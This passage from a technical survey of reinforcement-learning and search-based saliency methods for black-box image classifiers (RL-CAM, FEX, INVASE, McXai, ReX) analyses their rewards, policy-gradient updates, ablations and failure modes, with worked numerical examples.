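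Ranking patches by such small effects also requires precise probabilities. Adding noise to four of 50,176 pixels usually changes the probability very little, so most patches would tie if an online service rounded its probabilities to two decimals.

The loop tracks the probability of the photograph's correct label. If the classifier already gets the photograph wrong, the loop has nothing to do and produces no map. Explaining a mistake, which is often when people most want an explanation, would require tracking the class the classifier predicted instead.

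### What the agent receives and chooses

After the probing, the agent receives a state vector with four parts:

| Part of the state | Content |
|---|---|
| Addition list | Patches in order of sensitivity to added noise, most sensitive first |
| Removal list | Patches in order of sensitivity to having noise removed, least sensitive first |
| Probabilities | The classifier's current probabilities for the various classes |
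| Distances | How far the picture was from the original in each of the last four steps |

The distance is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. RL-CAM's agent works from the lists and numbers in this table, and its state doesn't include the photograph. RExL's agent instead processes the partly hidden picture with a ResNet-50.

For each action, the agent picks how many patches to distort, from 1 to 8, and how many to restore, which must be a smaller number. That leaves at most 36 combinations. If it picks 5 and 2, it adds noise to the first five patches in the addition list and restores the original pixels of the first two in the removal list. Because the agent always restores fewer patches than it distorts, noise generally builds up from step to step and moves the classifier towards a wrong answer.

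The reward is the shift of probability away from the true class, divided by the distance that the step added:

$$r_t = \frac{\Delta PD}{\Delta L_2}$$

$PD$ stands for probability dilution. The RL-CAM paper describes it only in words and has a minus sign in front of the fraction, apparently because it subtracts the altered picture's value from the original's. The 2025 follow-up gives a formula, where $p_g$ is the probability of the true class and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are those of its strongest rivals:

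$$PD = -\frac{1}{\log(1/p_g)} + \frac{1}{\log(1/p_1)} + \dots + \frac{1}{\log(1/p_n)}$$

Each fraction grows with its probability, very fast near 1. Suppose the classifier has only two classes and gives "pomeranian" 0.90 and "tennis ball" 0.10. Lowering "pomeranian" to 0.60 raises $PD$ by 8.2 (with natural logarithms), but lowering it from there to 0.30 raises $PD$ by only 2.8. The agent therefore gets more credit for lowering a confident prediction than for lowering an uncertain one by the same amount. This partly makes up for saturation, which RExL's reward doesn't correct for.

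Sarkar and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.95 by trying different values. With this factor, a reward ten steps away counts 60% as much as an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps away counts 8% as much.

To learn from these rewards, the agent uses a dueling deep Q-network. An ordinary deep Q-network estimates the expected return $Q(s,a)$ of every available action, as RExL's critic does, but there is no separate policy network. Once trained, the agent simply takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, each estimate moves towards a target made of the reward just received and the best estimate for the next state:

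$$r_t + 0.95 \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

The dueling version splits the last layer of the network in two. One part estimates the state's value $V(s)$, and the other estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$ of each action. The network usually combines them by adding the two and subtracting the average advantage. If $V$ is 2.0 and there are two actions, with advantages of 0.3 and −0.3, the $Q$ estimates are 2.3 and 1.7. The split helps when the choice of action makes little difference, because the network can learn how good a state is without learning the exact value of every action. In RL-CAM, distorting four patches instead of five probably matters little in many states.

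### Undoing moves instead of looking ahead

Sarkar and colleagues explain the reason for restoring patches by comparing the problem to a board game. A strong game program looks several moves ahead, and the number of positions it must examine grows exponentially with the depth of the search. If looking one move ahead takes $N$ evaluations, looking $d$ moves ahead takes on the order of $N^d$. With 12,544 patches, looking two moves ahead would mean evaluating about 157 million combinations.

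But RL-CAM, unlike a chess player, can take back a move. If a patch proves to be a poor choice, a later step restores it and puts noise somewhere else. Sarkar and colleagues compare this to replaying all the moves in a single step, and they give the complexity as $N$ instead of $N^d$.

The argument is right that undoing repairs choices that look bad in hindsight. A patch that seemed important at the start might be useless once its neighbours are noisy, and it will then come up on the removal list. But the saving comes from not looking ahead, since a method that always distorted the top-ranked patch and never restored anything would also take about $N$ evaluations per step.

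Undoing also can't find combinations that the ranking never suggests. Suppose again that the dog's two eyes are redundant, so the classifier fails only when both are disturbed. A two-move search would find the pair. RExL's agent can learn to find it too, because it picks the blocks itself and its return includes later drops. In RL-CAM, the patches on both eyes start low in the addition list, and the agent can only take patches from the top. It therefore can't choose to start with an eye, however well it has learned to estimate future rewards. Noise elsewhere may eventually make the classifier depend more on the eyes, but they would then move up the list because the ranking changed, not because the agent planned ahead.

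### From the altered picture to the map

When the classifier errs, some of the noise is probably unnecessary, as it may cover patches that seemed useful early on but no longer matter. The clean-up pass removes noise bit by bit, as long as the classifier's answer stays wrong. Noise in the remaining region is enough to change the answer, and the pass could remove no more of it.

This resembles one of Dabkowski and Gal's two definitions, the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification, but with slight noise instead of removal. RL-CAM doesn't guarantee the smallest region, and there may be many regions whose distortion changes the answer. Suppose noise on any two of three patches is enough to change it. If all three have noise when the loop ends, the clean-up will remove the noise from one. The map shows the other two patches as important and that one as irrelevant, although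 all three matter equally.

RL-CAM's map is a binary region made up of the patches whose pixels differ from the original. Agarwal and colleagues give every block a weight, so a RExL map can show that the dog's face mattered more than its paws. RL-CAM's patches are 256 times smaller than RExL's blocks, so its map can in principle follow much finer shapes, but it doesn't show which patches matter more than others. It therefore provides no ranking of pixels from which to compute a deletion or insertion score. Sarkar and colleagues instead measure how well the region overlaps outlines that people drew around the object.

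One could get graded weights from the same procedure, for instance by recording how much noise each patch ended up with or how early it entered the region, but the published evaluation uses only the region.

The RL-CAM paper doesn't report how large this region is, but the 2025 follow-up allows a rough estimate. With 2 by 2 patches, ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, the altered pictures ended up at an average L2 distance of 2.48 from the originals. Each addition of noise to a patch increases the squared distance by about 12 × 0.005 = 0.06. Since 2.48² is about 6.15, noise was added about 100 times to an average picture. If each addition fell on a different patch, the region would cover 0.8% of the photograph. Even at the largest distance in that test, 4.74, it would cover about 3%.

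Those tiny, scattered squares cover far less of the frame than most objects in ImageNet photographs do. If RL-CAM's settings were similar, its raw region couldn't match the outline of such an object as closely as the reported overlap scores suggest. Some further step would have to fill the gaps between patches, but the paper doesn't describe one, and anyone reproducing the maps would need to know it. Perhaps Sarkar and colleagues used stronger noise for the maps or smoothed the region before scoring it.

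Larger patches would produce more solid regions, but they need much more noise. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of RExL's blocks, the average distance in the 2025 tests rose from 2.48 to 63.45. Those tests measured how patch size and noise strength affected the attack, and included no maps.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

The agent has a smaller role than the method's name suggests. Exhaustive probing first selects and orders the candidate patches. The agent then sets two numbers per step, and the clean-up afterward determines which of the noisy patches stay in the map.

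If the top eight patches affect the classifier independently, distorting all eight at once saves several rounds of probing. If their effects overlap, the first two may produce most of the change, and the other six only add noise. The agent can learn from the state to tell these cases apart and, for instance, distort fewer patches when the classifier's answer is about to change.

The reward seems to favour small steps in almost any situation. Suppose that distorting four patches together raises the dilution by 4 and adds a distance of 2, for a reward of 2. If the agent distorts them one at a time, and each accounts for a quarter of both totals, it receives a reward of 2 four times, which totals 7.4 after discounting. The printed formula does not penalise extra steps. A good agent might therefore mostly pick small numbers of patches, and a fixed rule such as "distort two, restore one" might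 do nearly as well.

Replacing the agent with a fixed rule would show whether reinforcement learning improves the maps. The RL-CAM paper has no such test, so the contribution of reinforcement learning to its maps is unmeasured. The group had earlier compared the agent with a fixed rule, but only for the attack. With the agent choosing the counts, the attack took 169 queries on average and ended at a distance of 4.03, compared with 210 queries and 5.62 for a tuned fixed rule. The agent improved the attack, but the fixed rule could also carry it out. The improvement doesn't necessarily carry over to the maps. An attack with less noise could leave a tighter region, or the noise could be on different patches that overlap the object no better. Testing the maps would take little work, because the probing and the clean-up could stay exactly as they are.

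### Video and heart signals

*Robustness and Visual Explanation for Black Box Image, Video, and ECG Signal* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to classifiers of videos and of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Only the shape of the patches has to change. A patch is a short stretch of the signal in an ECG, and a small square that extends over several frames in a video. The agent still chooses how many patches to distort and how many to restore.

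The paper states that the platform highlights the critical segments of an ECG for clinicians, but the evidence in this short paper is thin. It reports better overlap scores than gradient-based and other methods but gives no figures. Its only example of a map is for a photograph of a cougar, and it shows none for an ECG or a video. Most of the results it summarises concern how reliably the attack makes classifiers fail.

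The paper also argues that the maps should be good because training rewards the agent for causing errors in few steps, so it learns to distort the part of the data that belongs to the predicted class. But in the 2023 design, the agent doesn't choose where the noise goes. The probing would rank the same patches first on the original picture even if the agent had never been trained.

Heart signals would be a demanding test because, in some rhythm disorders, much of the evidence is in the timing between beats. Slight noise on a short stretch of the signal doesn't move the beats, so a classifier could rely on their timing without any single stretch appearing sensitive. To check the maps, researchers could compare them with segments that cardiologists had marked, or train a classifier on signals with a known artificial feature and see whether the method finds it.

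## Can an agent learn to draw the whole map in one step?

An agent can learn to draw the whole map in one step. In FEX and an older method called INVASE, a network processes the unaltered photograph once and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every patch. Those numbers are the saliency map. By contrast, RExL's agent hides one block after another, and RL-CAM's agent may go through thousands of rounds of noise.

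During training, the numbers serve as probabilities. If the network gives a patch on the dog's face 0.7, a random draw leaves that patch visible 70% of the time. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The network outputs a keep-probability for every patch.
2. The computer draws a few random masks with those probabilities.
3. The classifier runs on the photograph under each mask, and a formula turns its output into a reward.
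4. An update to the network makes masks with high rewards more likely and masks with low rewards less likely.

After training, only step 1 remains.

### Why the classifier's derivative drops out

Write $g_i$ for the keep-probability of patch $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if a mask $m$ leaves that patch visible and 0 if it hides it. The draws for different patches are independent, so the probability of a whole mask is a product, and the expected reward is a sum over all masks:

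$$q_\theta(m) = \prod_i g_i^{m_i}(1-g_i)^{1-m_i}, \qquad J(\theta) = \sum_m q_\theta(m)\,R(m)$$

The agent's weights $\theta$ appear only in $q_\theta$. The reward $R(m)$ belongs to one particular masked photograph, and the classifier returns the same output for that photograph whatever the agent's weights are. Changing the weights only changes how often each masked photograph comes up. The derivative is therefore

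$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_m R(m)\,\nabla_\theta q_\theta(m) = \sum_m q_\theta(m)\,R(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(m)\big]$$

The middle step uses the fact that the derivative of $\log q$ is the derivative of $q$ divided by $q$. This substitution turns a sum over too many masks to compute into an average that can be estimated from a handful of random masks. The reward enters only as a number, so there is no need to differentiate the classifier. This is the one-step case of the policy gradient. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same derivation and lists the names that different fields use for the result, including score-function estimator, likelihood-ratio method and REINFORCE.

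If the network produces each $g_i$ by applying the function $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$ to a raw output $z_i$, the derivative of $\log q$ with respect to $z_i$ is $m_i - g_i$. Each mask therefore pushes $z_i$ by $R(m)(m_i - g_i)$. A positive reward raises $z_i$ for visible patches and lowers it for hidden ones.

The two-part photograph from the RISE example, with a face and a ball, shows how this works. The classifier gives "pomeranian" 0.8 with both visible, 0.9 with only the face, 0.1 with only the ball and 0 with neither. As in FEX, the reward is this probability divided by the number of visible patches. Here it is set to 0 when nothing is visible. Both keep-probabilities start at 0.5, so the four masks are equally likely. The last two columns show the push computed after subtracting the average reward, 0.35.

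| Visible | Reward | Push on face | Push on ball | Face, minus 0.35 | Ball, minus 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.40 | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Face | 0.90 | +0.450 | −0.450 | +0.275 | −0.275 |
| Ball | 0.10 | −0.050 | +0.050 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.175 | +0.175 |
| Average | 0.35 | +0.150 | −0.050 | +0.150 | −0.050 |

On average, the update raises the face and lowers the ball, as it should. Updates from single masks are less reliable. For example, the mask that shows only the ball raises the ball because its reward, though low, is positive.

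Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, fixes much of this. It leaves the average push unchanged because the probabilities of all masks add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta$ is zero:

$$\sum_m q_\theta(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(m) = \nabla_\theta \sum_m q_\theta(m) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A mask now counts as good only if it does better than usual. In the example, the variance of the push falls from 0.039 to 0.008 for the face and from 0.059 to 0.028 for the ball.

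The training signal is still quite noisy for a real photograph, because a single reward has to serve as feedback for all 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017) describes the estimator as unbiased but generally high in variance, and contrasts it with a lower-variance technique that uses the derivative of the function being optimised. Schinagl and colleagues use that derivative to train their explainer, which also draws a full map in one pass. FEX does without the derivative so that it can work with black-box access.

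The same identity can be used to estimate the classifier's gradient from queries. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to a photograph many times, multiply each noise sample by the class output it produced, and average the products. They train no agent, so every photograph needs a new batch of queries. They found the variance too high for large images, and reduced it by adding noise to only one random rectangle at a time.

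### INVASE, an earlier selector

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, 2019) trained a selector with policy gradients several years before FEX. The method uses three networks to pick out the features that matter for each input, such as a few measurements in a patient's record. The selector gives every feature a probability of being kept. The predictor network predicts the label from the kept features, and the baseline network predicts it from all of them.

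*Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) summarises the selector's goal as finding the set of features $S$ that minimises

$$D_{KL}\big(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_S)\big) + \beta\,|S|$$

The first term is a KL divergence, which here measures how much the label probabilities given only the selected features differ from those given all features. The second term adds a penalty $\beta$ for each selected feature. Because the method penalizes features instead of fixing their number, it can select three for one input and ten for another.

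Sampling yes-or-no masks blocks backpropagation from the predictor to the selector, as *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) notes, so the selector learns from the score-function gradient instead. Subtracting the baseline network's loss reduces the noise without changing the average update, because that loss doesn't depend on the mask.

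INVASE trains its predictor alongside the selector, on the features that the selector picks, instead of starting from a finished classifier. Covert and colleagues therefore treat the predictor as the model that INVASE explains. They also mention that this joint training is flawed because the choice of features can itself leak the label to the predictor. FEX queries a fixed classifier, which can't learn to use such signals.

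### What FEX sets out to compute

Pan and colleagues presented FEX in 2025 at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. They begin with a definition of importance that would take far too long to compute directly. A photograph with $N$ patches has $2^N$ possible masks. For each mask, they take the class probability and split it equally among the visible patches, since without prior knowledge there is no reason to favour one over another. The importance of a patch, which they call its empirical attribution, is the sum of its shares over all masks:

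$$\phi_i = \sum_m m_i\,\frac{f(m \odot x)}{|m|}$$

Here $f(m \odot x)$ is the class probability for photograph $x$ under mask $m$, and $|m|$ is the number of visible patches. In the two-part photograph, the face gets 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30 and the ball gets 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50.

This is very close to RISE, which weights each mask by $f$ instead of $f/|m|$. Dividing by $|m|$ matters when a photograph has two patches, but hardly matters when it has 196, because $|m|$ is then nearly constant. About 95% of all masks of 196 patches leave between 84 and 112 visible. The empirical attribution is therefore almost what RISE would produce with unlimited masks that switch each patch on or off independently.

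Pan and colleagues next turn the sum into an average. If $A$ is the total of $f/|m|$ over all masks, then $p(m) = f(m \odot x)/(A\,|m|)$ is a probability distribution over masks, and $\phi_i$ is proportional to the chance that a mask drawn from $p$ leaves patch $i$ visible. In the example, $A$ is 1.40, so the chances are 0.93 for the face and 0.36 for the ball.

Sampling from $p$ directly requires knowing all its values, so FEX replaces it with a multivariate Bernoulli distribution $q$, in which each patch is kept or dropped independently with a probability given by the network. The mean of $q$ is the list of keep-probabilities. If $q$ matched $p$, the network's output would be the attribution, with no need to average over masks.

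An agent that draws each patch independently can't represent connections between patches, such as a preference for masks that show one ear but not both. This matters less for the map, which needs only each patch's own chance of being visible.

To bring $q$ close to $p$, Pan and colleagues maximise the average of $f/|m|$ over $T$ masks drawn from $q$:

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{f(m_t \odot x)}{|m_t|}\right]$$

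They argue that an average under $p$ depends mainly on the masks to which $p$ gives high probability, so $q$ should concentrate on those. The formula is undefined for a mask that hides everything, so an implementation needs an extra rule for that case, such as setting the reward to 0.

### The update

In FEX, the state never changes. Every mask applies to the original photograph, so a trajectory of $T$ masks is just $T$ separate tries, and no action can set up a later one as in RExL. When Pan and colleagues subtract the expected return from the return after a particular mask, the terms for all the other masks cancel:

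$$A(m) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{f(m \odot x)}{|m|} - V(x)\right)$$

$V(x)$ is the average reward for photograph $x$ under the current policy. A second network, the value network, learns to predict it by minimising the squared error. Its prediction is a separate baseline for each photograph. This helps because the classifier is more confident about some photographs than others, so with a single baseline for all of them, almost any mask would look good on an easy photograph.

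The policy itself learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far one update can move a policy. It compares a mask's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and clips the ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{q_{\text{new}}(m)}{q_{\text{old}}(m)}, \qquad L = \min\big(\rho\,A(m),\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A(m)\big)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a common choice, a good mask stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%. Because a mask's probability is a product of one factor per patch, it reaches that limit quickly. If each of 196 factors rises by 0.1%, the product rises by about 22%.

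The full loss adds together the clipped PPO term, the value network's error with weight 0.5, an entropy term with weight 0.00001, and a KL term with weight 1. Entropy measures how random the policy is, and rewarding it encourages the agent to keep trying different masks. The printed loss is minimised, but the agent should maximise the clipped PPO term, so anyone reproducing FEX would need to put a minus sign in front of that term.

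The KL term is there because a classifier with many classes needs a map for each of them. The network outputs all the maps together, but training draws masks only for the class that the classifier ranks first. For each class $c$, the KL term averages the logarithms of the keep-probabilities over the patches, applies a softmax across classes, and compares the result with the classifier's probabilities. This amounts to comparing them with

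$$\frac{G_c}{\sum_{c'} G_{c'}}, \qquad G_c = \big(g_{c,1}\,g_{c,2}\cdots g_{c,N}\big)^{1/N}$$

where $G_c$ is the geometric mean of the map for class $c$. If the classifier gives "golden retriever" twice the probability of "Siamese cat", the retriever map should have twice the geometric mean of the cat map. Pan and colleagues show a photograph containing both animals. Without the KL term, the explainer can't tell the two classes apart, and with it the maps differ. The term controls only the overall level of each map and not where it is high, so the difference in location presumably comes from the term and the reward acting together.

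### What the ablations found

In an ablation, researchers change or remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Pan and colleagues ran theirs on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. This kind of classifier cuts the photograph into patches and lets them exchange information through attention, instead of sliding filters over the image as a convolutional network does. The paper reports no image experiments with a convolutional classifier. FEX needs only the classifier's outputs, so it would run on a ResNet-50 without changes. But a convolutional network might react differently to a photograph full of blank patches, which would change both the rewards and the maps.

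Both scores come from 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Each measures the area under the curve of the classifier's accuracy, the share of photographs it gets right, as patches are hidden. Lower is better when the most important patches are hidden first, and higher is better when the least important are hidden first. Because the scores use accuracy instead of class probability, they aren't comparable with the deletion scores for RExL and RISE.

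| Setting | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method: 1.3 million photographs, 5 masks each, KL weight 1 | 0.322 | 0.730 |
| 1 mask per photograph | 0.338 | 0.698 |
| 10 masks per photograph | 0.322 | 0.728 |
| 50,000 training photographs | 0.357 | 0.689 |
| KL weight 0.5 | 0.329 | 0.719 |
| KL weight 0 | 0.390 | 0.662 |
| U-Net as the explainer | 0.335 | 0.713 |

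Removing the KL term worsens the results most, even though its stated purpose is to separate the classes. Training on fewer photographs also worsens them. Using five masks instead of one improves the results, as one would expect if the extra masks average out some of the noise, but using ten gives no further improvement.

The last row is relevant to black-box use, where someone can only send queries to a classifier and may not know its architecture. By default, Pan and colleagues fine-tune an explainer that has the same architecture as the classifier, plus extra output layers. The U-Net, a convolutional design often used to outline objects, scores only slightly worse, so FEX doesn't seem to depend on sharing the classifier's architecture.

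Pan and colleagues report no ablation of the clipping, the value network or the entropy weight. Of the three, the entropy weight matters most for whether FEX computes what it is meant to compute.

### The reward favours a single mask

The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best output, or on several if they tie, so maximising expected reward does not make a policy match a distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse in the context of language models. It would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward.

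FEX's objective has the same property. In the two-part photograph, the expected reward is

$$J = 0.4\,g_{\text{face}}\,g_{\text{ball}} + 0.9\,g_{\text{face}}(1-g_{\text{ball}}) + 0.1\,(1-g_{\text{face}})\,g_{\text{ball}}$$

This is highest when $g_{\text{face}} = 1$ and $g_{\text{ball}} = 0$, whereas matching the attribution would require 0.93 and 0.36. The expected reward changes linearly with each keep-probability when the others are fixed, so at least one optimal policy is a mask of only zeros and ones.

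Here the collapsed map at least ranks the face above the ball, but it can be misleading when features are redundant. Suppose the left ear alone gives "pomeranian" 0.80, the right ear alone gives 0.79, and both together give 0.90. The attributions are 1.25 and 1.24, which are nearly equal. But the best single mask shows only the left ear, so a fully optimised map would give the left ear 1 and the right ear 0.

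Dividing by the number of visible patches also favours small masks. A single patch that gives the class a probability of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05. Twenty patches that together give 0.90 get only 0.045, although anyone looking for the evidence behind the answer would prefer the twenty. Showing one more patch increases the reward only if it raises the probability by more than the current average per visible patch, which is 0.045 for the twenty patches.

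The best mask may contain more than one patch. With 1,000 classes, one patch alone might give "pomeranian" a probability of only 0.001, while ten patches give 0.60 and earn a reward of 0.06. The optimum would then be a compact region that is enough for a fairly confident prediction, similar to Dabkowski and Gal's smallest sufficient region. That region is reasonable to show people, but it isn't the empirical attribution.

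The argument about high-probability masks also fails for a photograph with many patches. Suppose the average mask has a reward of 0.005 and the best one has a reward of 0.06. The best mask is then 12 times as likely under $p$ as an average one, but there are about $10^{59}$ masks, so the best one has almost no effect on the average over all of them. That average depends on the many ordinary masks that show about half the photograph.

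### What would match the attribution

An entropy term can prevent the collapse if it is large enough. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the policy that maximises expected reward plus $\alpha$ times entropy:

$$q^*(m) \propto \exp\big(R(m)/\alpha\big)$$

This is proportional to $f/|m|$ only if the reward is $\log(f/|m|)$ and $\alpha$ is 1. FEX uses $f/|m|$ as the reward and sets $\alpha$ to 0.00001. The entropy of 196 independent draws is at most 196 × log 2, or about 136, so switching from a fixed mask to completely random ones adds a bonus of at most 0.0014, much less than the 0.05 that one good patch could add.

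With the corrected objective, the agent in the two-part example would choose keep-probabilities of 1 for the face and 0.31 for the ball. These are close to the correct values of 0.93 and 0.36, but independent draws can't fully match $p$. The face's probability is 1 because hiding both parts gives a reward of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the agent must never do it.

Generative flow networks are designed for this kind of sampling. They learn to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds one high-reward behaviour (*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Training such a network is known to be equivalent to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with an entropy weight of 1, and *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) uses PPO for it. So FEX could probably keep its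 algorithm and change only the reward and the entropy weight.

One could also train the network without reinforcement learning, by drawing masks with fair coin flips, weighting each by $f/|m|$, and using supervised learning to predict which patches are visible in each mask. The best prediction for a patch is its chance of being visible under $p$. But these chances would all be close to 0.5, so the network would need many masks to learn the differences between them. For example, if showing a patch raises the average reward by 10%, its chance is only about 0.52.

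### Why the trained maps may not collapse

FEX's published maps highlight whole regions and score well, so training evidently doesn't reach the harmful extreme. Pan and colleagues don't discuss the problem, so the explanations below are inferences from FEX's design.

The KL term probably helps keep map values from shrinking too far. A map for "pomeranian" with one patch at 1 and 195 patches at 0.001 has a geometric mean of about 0.001. If the map for "tennis ball" were 0.01 everywhere, its geometric mean would be about ten times larger, even though the classifier strongly favours "pomeranian". The KL term would then push the low values in the "pomeranian" map back up. This protection is incomplete because the term depends only on the ratios between maps, so it has no effect if the maps for all classes shrink together.

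Short training is probably another reason the keep-probabilities don't fully collapse to a single mask. Pan and colleagues train for one epoch, or one pass through the collection, and clipping keeps each update small. The variety of photographs wouldn't prevent collapse if training went on long enough, because the expected reward over a group of similar photographs is also highest for a single mask. Stopping early leaves the keep-probabilities partway to that mask.

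Early training also happens to follow the empirical attribution. When every keep-probability is 0.5, all masks are equally likely, and the average push on patch $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(m)(m_i - 0.5)\big] = \frac{\phi_i - A/2}{2^N}$$

In the two-part photograph, this gives (1.30 − 0.70) / 4 = 0.15 for the face and (0.50 − 0.70) / 4 = −0.05 for the ball, the same averages as in the table of pushes. The first updates therefore rank the patches in the same order as the attribution does. The preference for one mask dominates only later, when the policy has moved away from even odds. A real network adjusts shared weights and needn't start at 0.5, so this holds only roughly for FEX, but it suggests that a briefly trained agent could be closer to the definition than a fully trained one.

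The scores from hiding patches can't settle this because they depend only on the ranking of the patches. A map that had nearly collapsed could still rank a patch at 0.01 above one at 0.001. Even without the KL term, FEX scores 0.390 and 0.662, much better than the 0.635 and 0.579 for a random ranking. Pan and colleagues also measure how well the patches with above-average values overlap the labelled object. That score depends on the values, and a map with a single high patch would usually do badly on it, but it compares the map with the object, not with the empirical attribution. A direct test would estimate the empirical attribution for a few hundred photographs using a very large number of random masks, and compare it with FEX's maps after a tenth of an epoch, one epoch and ten epochs. If the maps become less like the attribution while the average reward keeps rising, the objective is the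 cause.

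## What does a trained agent gain over searching each image afresh?

A trained agent can explain a new image quickly, but only after millions of training steps. Searching each image separately requires no training beforehand. RISE does this with random masks. Other methods choose their queries more carefully, and some plan ahead much as an agent does.

### McXai: two games on one image

*MCXAI* (Huang, Schaal and colleagues, 2022) turns the explanation of a single answer into a one-player game. Each move hides one feature, such as a pixel, by replacing it with a constant.

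The first game starts from an image the classifier gets right and ends when its answer becomes wrong, so the features hidden along the way supported the right answer. The second game starts from a wrong answer and ends when it becomes right, so it finds features that misled the classifier. It can start from a genuine mistake or from the last position of the first game. McXai can therefore explain errors, which RL-CAM's loop can't do.

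In one example, a classifier gives a photograph a 93% probability of showing a cat. Hiding the three strongest features from the first game, which lie on the cat's eye and whiskers, lowers the probability to 71%. Then hiding the features from the second game, which lie on human skin, raises it to 80%.

The player gets a reward only at the end of the game:

$$r = (1-\eta)\left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right) + \eta\,q$$

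Here $l$ is the number of moves, $L$ is the maximum allowed, and $q$ is how far the probability of the true class moved in the intended direction. A game that exceeds $L$ moves scores 0. Huang and colleagues weight both parts equally by setting $\eta$ to 0.5. With $L = 10$, a player who overturns the answer in four moves and lowers the probability by 0.6 scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, while a player who does the same in two moves scores 0.7.

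To find good moves, McXai uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the original image, and each branch hides one more feature. In every round, the search follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new branch, and finishes the game with random moves. It then credits the reward to every branch on the path. To choose between branches, it adds a bonus for rarely tried ones to the average reward $\mu_a$:

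$$\mu_a + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

where $n$ counts the visits to the current position and $n_a$ the visits to branch $a$. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. Hiding the muzzle has an average reward of 0.6 after 60 tries, and hiding an eye has 0.5 after 5 tries. The totals are 0.99 and 1.86, so the search tries the eye next.

The tree stores a separate average for hiding the right eye after the left one, which can reveal that the two matter together. A small network also learns from these averages to predict which new branch to add. McXai therefore learns, but only about the current image. The paper describes no way to reuse the tree or the network on another image.

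### How well McXai did

Huang and colleagues compared McXai with the popular methods LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly masked copies of the input. SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of features. For 50 examples from each dataset, they hid features in the order of importance given by each method and counted how many they had to hide before the classifier changed its answer.

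| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | McXai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (784 pixels) | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Faces (4,096 pixels) | 24.9 | 17.6 | 5.6 |
| News articles (15,698 features) | 46.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

McXai needed the fewest steps to overturn the network's answer on both image datasets, but the test favours it because its reward encourages doing so in few steps, which LIME and SHAP don't try to do. The result shows that the search works, but is weaker evidence about whether its explanations are better in other ways.

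In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues masked the misleading features in 2,500 training photographs of cats and dogs, then retrained five classifiers on the original and altered photographs together. Average accuracy rose for all five, by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. However, repeated runs of the same classifier typically varied by 1 to 5 points, so most of these gains could be due to chance. The altered copies also doubled the training set, and masking random pixels might have helped as much, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

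The search is slow. McXai took about five minutes for each cat or dog photograph, which had 16,384 pixels to choose from.

### Other ways to search

Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, improve on the sliding grey square by choosing its position and size. After each query, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the effect of every possible square and the uncertainty of each prediction. They place the next square where the expected improvement on the best result so far is largest. After 200 queries, the model's predictions form the saliency map.

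In tests on 500 ImageNet photographs, the method beat squares on a fixed grid and performed about as well as gradient-based methods. It needs 200 queries, while RISE used 4,000 for the same classifier, VGG16. But its squares are large, and even the smallest measures 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the area of VGG16's usual input. Like the sliding square, the method can also miss redundant regions that are far apart.

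*Vysvětlitelnost modelů pro zpracování obrazu pomocí lokální selekce vlastností* (Halmazňa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Masaryk University in Brno, searches for the single connected region of a photograph whose removal most weakens the classifier's answer. The method divides the photograph into small segments, starts from a promising one, and adds neighbours until the region reaches a set size.

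The thesis compares several search strategies, including Monte Carlo graph search, which fixes a weakness of McXai's tree. Hiding an ear and then the muzzle gives the same picture as hiding them in the opposite order, but the tree stores the two as different positions. With five hidden features, it can store the same picture 120 times. Graph search merges these duplicates, but a simpler strategy did better overall. It uses random trials to choose each segment and commits to that choice before choosing the next.

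ReX, the method of Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, has no connection to RExL despite the similar name. It starts from a definition: an explanation is a set of pixels that is enough for the classifier's original answer when everything else is masked, and from which no pixel can be dropped. Finding such a set exactly would take far too long, so ReX approximates it:

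1. Split the photograph at random into four rectangles, and query the classifier on the combinations of them.
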